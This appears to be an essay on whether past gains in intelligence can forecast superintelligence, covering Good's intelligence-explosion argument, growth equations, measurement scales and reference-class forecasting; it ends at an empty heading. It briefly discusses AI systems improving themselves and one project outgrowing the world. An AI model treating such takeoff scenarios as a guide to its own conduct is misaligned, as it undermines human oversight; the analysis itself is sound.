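# Past increases in intelligence as a guide to superintelligence

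## What is being forecast, and why people look to the past

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all mental work. Nobody has built one, so people try to forecast it by looking at how other things became more capable, such as a pupil through schooling, a company through experience, the sciences through research, and the human lineage through evolution. Some conclude that AI will improve gradually and in many places at once. Others conclude that a single system could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months, or even days. They disagree partly about the facts, such as how much more effort each scientific discovery now takes, and partly about which facts are relevant to AI.

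### Good's argument

The classic argument for a sudden rise in intelligence comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design an even better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

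The term "intelligence explosion" is now used a little more broadly, to mean a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a chain in which each system builds a successor that is better at AI research. The chain can begin while people still do nearly all of the work. A general economic boom does not count, even an enormous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the best-known defender of a fast explosion, makes this distinction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His reason is that an economy full of copied human-level minds might double every few months without containing any mind smarter than a human.

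The explosion follows only with a further premise about the size of the steps, although Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls this premise the proportionality thesis: a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved system can design. If each gain instead made possible a gain only half as large, every machine could still design a better one, as Good said, but there would be no explosion. Gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, never add up to more than 20.

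The time each step takes matters as much as its size. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron by splitting uranium atoms, and dies away if the average is below one. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and the reaction could not have sustained itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky adds that uranium is not intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy. But the same arithmetic applies to any process whose output produces more output.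 In AI the corresponding delay is the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one version of a system to its improved successor.

### Reference classes

A homeowner who wants to know what a new kitchen will cost can add up the cupboards, tiles and labour, or she can ask ten neighbours with similar houses what theirs cost in the end. Suppose her builder quotes 20,000 dollars, and most of the neighbours paid about a quarter more than their builders had quoted. Then 25,000 dollars is a better guess, even though she doesn't know what will go wrong. The ten kitchens are her reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to set expectations for it.

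Psychologists call the neighbours' figure the outside view and the itemised sum the inside view. Yudkowsky, who is critical of using the outside view for AI, reports the experiments in its favour. People who predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping tend to be far too optimistic, and they do better if they recall when they finished last year. Asking them to picture the details, such as where and when they will shop, makes their estimates worse.

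Forecasters have no past superintelligences to study, so they turn to cases that share only some features with superintelligence. Most of these cases fall into four families.

Individual learning is the most familiar. One person becomes more capable through schooling and practice, and the usual lesson is how much that depends on other people. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky grants the point for the board game Go: not even the most talented player, forced to reinvent the game's strategy alone, could expect to beat a professional of the lowest rank. (He goes on to point out that the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play far above human level in three days.)

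Organisations can do things that none of their members could do alone. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, told the podcast host Richard Hanania in the interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that any ordinary corporation is "a superintelligence of sorts". Hanson added that corporations also improve themselves, but not very fast.

People have put more deliberate effort into science than into any other attempt to know more. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that science advances at a steady, linear pace even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially.

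Evolution is the only process so far to have produced human-level intelligence from something much less intelligent. Yudkowsky sees its record as evidence for fast gains in intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving the brain does not seem to have become drastically harder. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but he thinks a fuller analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

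### The input question and the output question

These cases bear on two questions, and a case that is good evidence on one can be worthless on the other. The input question is what makes a system more intelligent, and how hard each further gain is. The output question is what a more intelligent system can do that a less intelligent one cannot.

By Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 on Elo, the standard rating scale, and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor at 2.4 billion. Better software gave about 500 more points with about a fifth of the computing power. This helps answer the input question by showing how much hardware better algorithms can replace in one domain. It doesn't help with the output question, because Deep Rybka 3 can use its greater strength only to win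 more games of chess.

A comparison between humans and chimpanzees has the opposite defect. Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, and only humans have walked on the Moon. MIRI's reply to Chollet uses this gap to argue that large differences in cognitive ability go with large differences in power over the environment. The comparison deserves weight as evidence on output, although the two species also differ in accumulated knowledge. But it doesn't show how many years of engineering lie between a machine at the chimpanzee's level and one at ours. To estimate that, a forecaster needs to know how long evolution took and under what pressures, and needs some reason to think that engineers face similar difficulties.

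A further complication is that output also depends on accumulated knowledge, as another example in the same reply shows. A person from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky uses this to illustrate how a superintelligence's methods might look to us. But the brains of 1517 were as good as those of 2017, and the whole difference came from knowledge that people had built up in between. The example therefore shows the effect of added knowledge, and a further argument is needed to extend it to added intelligence.

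Researchers have a standard equation for the input question, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability, dA/dt is how fast capability grows, k is a constant, and r is the growth exponent. If r is 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and growth is faster than exponential. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought tried to settle the matter from the past record. It compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and found that the improvement has probably outpaced the effort. This is evidence for a self-sustaining loop, but it doesn't show what the resulting systems could do.

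No equation of comparable standing exists for the output question, so people use thought experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks what would have happened if all the discoveries of the century after 1925 had arrived in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

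An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the other. A reader may accept that research grows harder with every discovery, expect superintelligence to take a century, and still think that it would transform the world. Another may expect rapid gains in measured ability but doubt that they will achieve much, because laboratories, factories and voters will still act no faster than before. Hanson's example of the corporation is useful partly because it bears on both questions. A corporation can do more than any individual, yet none has taken over the world or improves itself at an explosive rate.

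### The main parties

Hanson and Chollet both see past progress as gradual or widely spread, for different reasons. Hanson told Hanania that any one innovation has usually made a modest difference to one region or industry, and that any one organisation is a small part of the world. He therefore thinks a local takeoff, in which one project rapidly outgrows the rest of the world combined, is very unlikely. He does expect growth to speed up, but across the whole economy rather than through a single machine that leaves everyone else behind. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky reprints, Hanson counted four past jumps in the rate of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and suggested that after the next one the world economy might double in somewhere between a week and a month.

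In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves but says that this typically does not lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation. When one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck, an input that limits progress however much the other inputs grow. In his own summary of a 2017 essay, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that the present bottleneck for human beings is the environment, not the brain. If he is right, a better brain in the same surroundings would gain less than Good supposed.

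In his 2008 debate with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue that AI could improve quickly, but he distrusts most other comparisons. He argues that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make equivalent improvements to itself. He also thinks the outside view works for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is very like last year's, and that it should fail when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. This objection also applies to his own use of evolution. He responds by asking for a causal model of what investment in thinking yields that fits all the historical cases at once, rather than an extrapolation from one favourite case.

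Others would rather avoid comparisons. *Against most AI risk analogies*, a forum essay, argues that people choose analogies for the images they evoke. For example, one researcher compared AI to a baby chimpanzee that might grow up to tear its owner's face off, rather than to a golden retriever. The essay accepts analogies that explain a concept, but argues that conclusions should rest on detailed arguments about AI itself. It mostly criticizes analogies for how an AI would behave. Records of growth over time are a different kind of evidence, but the charge of selective choice applies to them too. One commenter replied that the essay's own "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends also rests on informal intuition, only less openly.

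### Why the question is practical in late 2026

AI systems already do part of the work in Good's loop by writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists restrictions that companies or governments could place on the process, such as a monthly limit on capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels. Whether such measures are worthwhile depends heavily on how fast the loop would run without them, and experts disagree widely about that speed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes one camp that expects better software alone to produce several years of progress in one year, and another that expects scarce computing power or increasingly hard research problems to hold progress back. Both camps have to decide how far to rely on the past as a guide.

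A forecaster who wants to use past increases in intelligence as a guide first has to define "more intelligent", since exam marks, company profits and brain volumes measure different things. The next step is to choose cases and test whether each applies to AI. Only then is it worth reading the evidence in detail, from schooling and expertise, firms, science and evolution. After that, the forecaster has to answer the argument that no past case is a guide, check the comparisons against what AI has done so far, and combine what remains into a forecast.

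## Deciding what "more intelligent" means before comparing

Two AI models can swap ranks when the measure changes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives a loss of about 0.876 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and about 0.902 for its o3. Lower is better, so GPT-4.5 ranks ahead on this measure, but o3 leads by 149 to 137 on an index of overall capability. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

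The question of which model is more intelligent has no answer until someone chooses a measure, and saying how much more intelligent it is also requires a scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index on which GPT-5 first scored 2.7 and now scores 150. The score rose because Epoch changed the units, not because GPT-5 improved.

### Four candidates

The broadest candidate definition is average performance over many tasks. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal measure is a number between 0 and 1 that averages an agent's expected performance over every environment it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. Intelligence has a ceiling on this measure, reached by an ideal agent called AIXI that no computer could run. Nobody can calculate the average in practice, so researchers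 use collections of tests instead, such as Epoch's index, which combines about 50 tests.

Chollet prefers to define intelligence as efficiency at learning new tasks. He would measure capability per unit of input, counting training data, computing power and any knowledge the designers built in as input. If two pupils both score 80 in a French exam, one after 20 hours of study and the other after 200, they have performed equally well, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent. By the same reasoning, an AI system that scores higher only because it trained on a hundred times more text may not have become more intelligent.

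Speed is easier to measure, but it is a poor stand-in for intelligence. Hutter points out that if a mind and its world sped up together, the mind would notice nothing. A mind that sped up alone would have more time to think between observations and should make better decisions, up to a point. But humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. The distinction matters because in several recent models of an intelligence explosion, A stands for computational efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a given amount of computing power yields. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls explosive growth in A a "labour explosion", which produces far more work from AIs that may be no more intelligent than before.

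The last candidate is power over the environment, the measure behind the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If we define intelligence as power, the answer to the output question, whether more intelligence would bring more power, is yes by definition. The definition would also rank bacteria highly because, as Hutter notes, they are very successful at surviving and replicating, even though they are not very intelligent. It is better to treat power as a possible result of intelligence and check case by case whether it follows.

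### Is there one thing to improve?

Hanson doubts that "intelligence" names anything that a machine could improve all at once. In *The Betterness Explosion* he imagines someone who discovers a grand unified theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After a few rounds this person can win elections or raise an army, and soon rules the world. Nobody worries about this, because "betterness" is our word for whatever we want more of, and we have no reason to expect a single theory behind it. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is much the same. An intelligent person, company or machine has many useful capacities, and there is usually no quick way to improve them all. He allows an exception for artificial handicaps, such as being drugged, where a person regains many abilities at once when the drug wears off.

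Recent AI is partial evidence against Hanson's view. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) reports that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, much as people do. Kaplan says that researchers can use pretraining loss, a single number, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That looks like a general lever of the kind Hanson thought rare. But it isn't the only one, since three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. Scores on different tests would also rise together if companies worked on many abilities separately before each release. So Hanson's challenge still has some force. Anyone who predicts a fast, general rise in intelligence should be able to say what would raise all the capacities at once.

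Chollet goes further than Hanson and says, in the essay that MIRI's reply quotes, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He thinks that intelligence is always specific to a situation and that the human brain is specialised in the problem of being human. He doubts that a human brain would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus.

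Yudkowsky answers that the theorem covers every possible world, including worlds without any patterns, and that ours has plenty. He illustrates this with ways of predicting coin flips. The narrowest always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead bases its estimate on past flips. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give 151/227, or about 67%. Within a few hundred flips it does almost as well as the fixed guess on the 73% coin, and it can handle any other bias too. A human can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails and then predict each flip almost with certainty, whereas Laplace's rule would converge on a one-third chance of heads.

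I find no room in this example for the claim that every problem-solver is equally specialised.

Each of these predictors handles nearly everything the next narrower one does, and more, so they fall into a clear order. But the example doesn't show how to rank two systems that are good at different things, or how much more general a person is than Laplace's rule.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that most comparisons between AI and people are of that harder kind. AI systems combine superhuman strengths with mistakes that few humans would make. Turning such a profile into a single score requires deciding how much each task counts, and the two philosophers think any such decision is arbitrary. Suppose a specialist system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, while an all-rounder scores 60 in both. With equal weights, the specialist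 leads by 65 to 60. If vision counts double, the all-rounder leads by 60 to 57. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence presupposes that levels of intelligence can be ordered along its vertical axis, so if they can't be, whatever is growing exponentially isn't intelligence.

Their argument doesn't apply when one system is best at everything. A system that scores 95 in both subjects beats the specialist and the all-rounder under any weights. Superintelligence is by definition close to that case, so people can discuss it without ranking all minds on one scale. But they have to choose weights before they can say that AI is halfway to superintelligence, or that the remaining gap is as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a lopsided system is much more likely than one that leads in everything.

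### The growth equation

Once a forecaster has a quantity, A, to represent capability and a way to put numbers on it, the equation dA/dt = kA^r describes how its growth rate depends on its level. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement. If r is 0.5, doubling capability makes improvement only 41% faster, and if r is 2, it makes improvement four times as fast. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The figures in the table are based on a first doubling that takes a year.

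| r | Type of growth | Successive doublings, in years | Time to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | 75 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Just under 2 years |

In the last row, the doubling times add up to two years, at which point A is infinite. This is a vertical asymptote, and the equation produces one for every r above 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Researchers expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail, as an exponential model of population growth does when food runs out.

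Economists build r out of simpler parts. In one model that Ord reviews, r = 1 + λ − β. The term λ measures how much research speeds up with more researchers. It is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the pace of research, and lower if they get in each other's way. The term β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AI systems are the researchers and computing power stays fixed, better software means more researchers. Growth is then faster than exponential if λ exceeds β. Estimates of both come from the record of research, and people dispute them.

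### Chess on two scales

The value of r depends on the scale as well as on the facts, as chess shows. In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against Good. He showed that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and chess algorithms had improved exponentially. Felten suggested that designing machines might be similar. If a machine's speed at improving machines grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, then its intelligence after time T grows like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line, and there is no explosion.

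But Elo is itself a logarithm. Its underlying model gives each player a strength, and the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. Strength is proportional to 10^(Elo/400), so a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. A lead of 100 points means 1.78 times the strength, so the stronger player can expect to score 64%. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year, which means their strength grew by about 33% a year, since 10^(50/400) = 1.33. Over 30 years that makes 1,500 Elo points, or a 5,600-fold increase in strength. For the same games, r is 0 when measured in Elo, which rose by a constant amount each year, and 1 when measured in strength, which rose by a constant percentage.

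Felten's argument gives a different answer if strength replaces Elo, although it still doesn't support Good. He puts the growth of computing power at 60% a year. If strength grew by 33% a year, each doubling of computing power raised it by about half, or by less if better algorithms also count as an input. Returns still diminish, but much less than a logarithm implies. If machine design worked the same way, r would be about 0.6 and intelligence would grow roughly as T^2.6, so ten times as long would bring several hundred times as much growth. This is slower than exponential growth but much faster than linear growth.

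Readers objected to the choice of scale, and Felten replied in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that rescaling can turn linear growth into exponential growth, but he considered Elo the natural measure, partly because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. That is a good reason to use Elo for human tournaments, but it doesn't show whether a designer's productivity would follow Elo or strength, which his argument depends on.

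Felten made a better point about ceilings. Suppose a program makes a wrong move 1% of the time and a game lasts 50 moves. It plays roughly half its games perfectly, and it would draw those against a perfect opponent. That earns it at least 25% of the points, which puts it within 200 Elo points of perfect play. Felten cited research that put perfect play at around 3,600, and the best programs were already at 3,400 to 3,500, so growth had to level off soon, whether measured in Elo or in strength.

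An unusual scale can even hide an upper limit. Hutter imagines a chess program whose quality, I, rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), a quality of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and perfect play becomes infinite. The average time between failures, a measure engineers use, behaves in a similar way. It goes to infinity when a system's accuracy reaches its maximum of 100%.

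The best-known charts of AI progress raise the same problem. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially, while Epoch's index has risen closer to a straight line. Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same progress on different axes. By his figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more than the whole previous history of AI, which Lewis finds absurd. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder, so the logarithm of the horizon would be closer to what we mean by ability. This is reasonable, but it rests on intuition about what counts as a big improvement, and no measurement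 confirms it.

### Generation time

Ord proved that whether growth reaches a vertical asymptote depends above all on the generation time. The scale matters less, because if strength passed every finite level by a certain date, its logarithm would too.

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems arrive in steps, because each one takes time to design and train. Suppose r is 2 and each step lasts a year, so that capability rises every year by its own square. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, yet capability is finite at every date, because only a limited number of one-year steps fit into any period and each adds a finite amount, however large.

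Growth can reach an asymptote only if the steps become shorter. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, gave an example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and the researchers are AI systems that run on the new computers. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

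The steps must also shrink fast enough for capability to reach an asymptote. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total eventually exceeds any number of years, and there is no asymptote. If the nth step lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total is about 100 years. Ord's theorem is that capability reaches an asymptote exactly when the step lengths have a finite total and the gains have an infinite one. Bigger gains can't make up for steps that shrink too slowly, so even multiplying capability by 2^A at every step produces no asymptote on the 1/n schedule. Adding just 1/n at every step is enough to produce one on the 1/n^1.01 schedule.

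Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology might take decades, and better pretraining takes months. Changes to the software around a fixed model can take seconds, but the possible improvements probably run out quickly. He thinks a plausible explosion would speed up while generation times fell, continue at a fast exponential rate once they reached a minimum, and finally level off. Such an explosion could still be dangerous. Even if AI research only ran ten times faster and the shape of the curve didn't change, each year would bring a decade of progress.

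Rising growth rates are weak evidence that capability is approaching a vertical asymptote, where it would become infinite at a finite date. If capability grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, it is growing faster than exponentially. But if that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

### Checks on a claim about growth

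Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems "are becoming exponentially more powerful". The sentence doesn't name a quantity, so nobody can test it. Claims that intelligence or knowledge grew only linearly often don't name one either.

- What grew? A chess rating, a response speed and a company's revenue can all grow exponentially, and they are evidence about different things.
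- What does one unit mean? *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends checking the units first. It also suggests putting sample outputs from older and newer models side by side, which avoids the need for a number. If the data only rank the systems, they don't support any growth rate.
- Does the result survive a change of scale? If taking a logarithm turns "exponential" into "linear", the claim needs a reason to prefer one scale. In an argument about feedback, the reason has to concern how that quantity affects the speed of research.
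- Are the inputs and outputs on comparable scales? Felten compared computing power, a raw quantity, with Elo, a logarithm. The same question applies to the claim that science advances linearly while the number of scientists grows exponentially.
- Is there a ceiling? Scores flatten near 100% whether or not the systems have stopped improving.
- Did the test change along the way? Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Lewis notes that many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about that time, and that they may exaggerate the gains of models built for such work.
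- Did anyone try other curves? Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several to each of four measures, including straight lines and hyperbolas, and compared how well they predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This method can pick the best curve for a given axis, but it can't pick the axis.
- If the claim is that growth will run away, how long does each round of improvement take now, and what would stop it from getting shorter?

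## Choosing past cases and testing whether they carry over

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The similarities were real, but they were weak evidence, because nobody had shown that moons or rotation had anything to do with the origin of life on Earth. People who compare AI with earlier gains in intelligence often make the same mistake, listing what two cases have in common without explaining how those features produced the result.

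### What makes an analogy good

The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote such arguments as a table, with the familiar case in one column and the new case in the other. Similarities run across the table, and causes and effects run down each column. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), she accepted an analogy only if the similarities were causally linked to the outcome in the familiar case and no known difference removed an essential part of that link in the new one. For example, physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, and their theory relied on the total amount of fluid staying the same. When they discovered that the total amount of heat can change, the analogy failed Hesse's test.

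Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher of analogy, would have the forecaster first explain how the known features led to the outcome in the old case. The forecaster needs that explanation to tell which differences matter, because those are the ones that would break the link. Galileo's argument for mountains on the Moon holds up well by this standard. Through his telescope he saw points of light just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, the rising sun also strikes the peaks before the valleys. Light and shadow work the same way in both places, so the same explanation applies, and Galileo could even estimate the mountains' height.

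Counting similarities between two cases can mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple organisms might live on Mars too. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but it was a better place for life then. The Antarctic microbes tolerate the cold but don't benefit from it.

Hesse's rule is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal connection between those properties and attraction to pointed metal. But Franklin called for an experiment to test his prediction. Nobody can run a trial superintelligence to check a forecast, so a forecaster needs to know the causal connection more than Franklin did.

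Hanson observes that corporations improve themselves, but slowly. Before applying this to AI, a forecaster has to explain why they improve slowly. If it is because people take months to hire and years to train, the result may not carry over, because a company can copy software in minutes. If it is because every change has to fit in with hundreds of other parts of the organisation, the result might well carry over, because large software systems have the same problem.

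### Reference-class forecasting

Forecasters often can't list all the causes of an outcome. Reference-class forecasting instead relies on the results of similar past cases. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) divides it into three steps: choosing a class of similar past cases, finding the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new case in that distribution.

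Kahneman learned the value of this on a project to write a new school curriculum in Israel. The team members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He realised that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. He also thought his team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

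The expert had known these facts but had not thought to use them. Professional planners make the same mistake. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, and roads 20.4% more, and that forecasts did not improve over the 70 years of data. Britain adopted reference classes for large transport projects in 2004. The method gives a range of overruns as well as an average. Judging by past rail projects, a planner would need to add 40% to a budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 68% to cut the risk of an overrun to one in ten.

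*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found that it usually helps. But one comparison found that it beat other methods only when the past projects were very similar to the new one, and a long case study of a Danish megaproject found no benefit. A broad class of past projects, such as all road projects, provides plenty of data but mixes unlike cases, while a narrow class may be too small for statistics. Some projects have no past examples of the same kind. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for instance, so planners have to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Flyvbjerg accepts that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to forecast superintelligence.

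Every event belongs to many classes, and these can lead to different predictions. Cantarelli and colleagues give average cost overruns of 40% for rail and 157% for Olympic Games, so a city planning a billion-dollar railway for an Olympics could expect to pay $1.4 billion or $2.57 billion, depending on which class it uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Alan Hájek has argued that it affects every major account of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the problem is milder for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once. This is little help to a forecaster of superintelligence, who has only one case to predict.

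Knowing the causes does help in choosing which past cases to use. If Olympic projects overrun because the opening date can't move, then a new railway should be compared with them if it has to open in time for the Games. If it can open a year late, it should be compared with other railways.

### Five tests and a check on levels

These ideas lead to five tests for any past case, or set of cases, that someone offers as a guide to AI.

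- *Same cause.* What produced the outcome in the old case, and is it present in the new one? A forecaster who can't answer has found a resemblance, which may still be worth investigating.
- *Same bottleneck.* Does whatever limited the old case also limit the new one? A surgeon takes more than a decade to train, and so does the next surgeon. A company can copy a trained AI system, so the time it takes to train surgeons is a poor guide to how fast the supply of AI labour can grow. On the other hand, each copy needs computer chips, which may turn out to be the new limit.
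- *Same range.* Does the forecast stay within the sizes and speeds on record? A child who is 1.4 metres tall at ten and has been growing six centimetres a year will not be 2.6 metres tall at thirty.
- *Enough cases.* How much would the answer change if someone removed one case or added another?
- *No selection by result.* Did anyone choose the cases because of how they turned out? A list of famous breakthroughs will show that progress is sudden, because steady improvements rarely become famous. The remedy is to write down the criteria first, gather every case that meets them, and only then look at the outcomes.

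No formula combines the answers. The philosopher John Norton argues that none can, because the soundness of an analogy always depends on particular facts about the two cases. Forecasters can use the tests to decide which facts to look for, and a case that fails one test can still support a modest conclusion. For example, the conclusion that AI might improve slowly because companies do requires much less support than an 80% probability that it will.

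Comparisons with evolution need an extra check, because people use the word for three different things. The first is evolution itself, a search process that tried out variants over many generations. Its counterpart in AI is the research and training that produce a model. The second is the human brain, which the search produced, and its counterpart is the trained model. The third is what human minds have brought about, such as farms, cities and Moon landings, and its counterpart is whatever AI systems bring about in the world.

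Showing that two cases are similar at one level does not show that they are similar at another. If researchers found that a trained model stores memories much as a brain does, that would be a similarity between the two minds. It would not show that AI researchers face the same obstacles as natural selection, which is a claim about the search, or that AI could displace people as people displaced other apes, which is a claim about effects. Facts about the search mostly bear on the input question, and facts about effects mostly bear on the output question. The same check is useful outside biology. In a school, for example, the teaching methods are the process, the pupils' abilities are the result, and their later earnings are an effect.

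### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998) made one of the best-known forecasts from past cases in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He treated two million years of economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, called modes, with a jump in the growth rate between modes. His measure is world product, the market value of everything people produce. Nobody recorded this for most of history, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population, since consumption per person stayed roughly constant until recently.

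Hanson fitted two curves to the data. One is a simple sum of exponentials. The other, which he prefers, blends an old economy x with a new economy y by the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a near 0 makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry it is 0.094, perhaps because industry and farming helped each other.

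| Mode | Doubling time in the blend | Jump in growth rate | Doubling time in the sum | Jump in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | | 230,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 860 years | 267-fold |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | | | 58 years | 15-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | 15 years | 4-fold |

The two jumps in the blend average about 200-fold. World product was doubling roughly every 15 years when Hanson wrote, so another 200-fold jump would cut the doubling time to about 27 days. The economy would then double about 13 times a year and grow roughly 10,000-fold each year.

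Hanson's own forecasts are even faster. The paper starts from the blend's 6.3-year doubling time and arrives at one of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he forecasts a doubling time of a week to a month, based on past jumps of 60-fold to 250-fold. That range also fits a starting point of about six years, but the article gives 15 years. Starting from 15 years, the same jumps would give a doubling time of three weeks to three months.

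### How the forecast does on the tests

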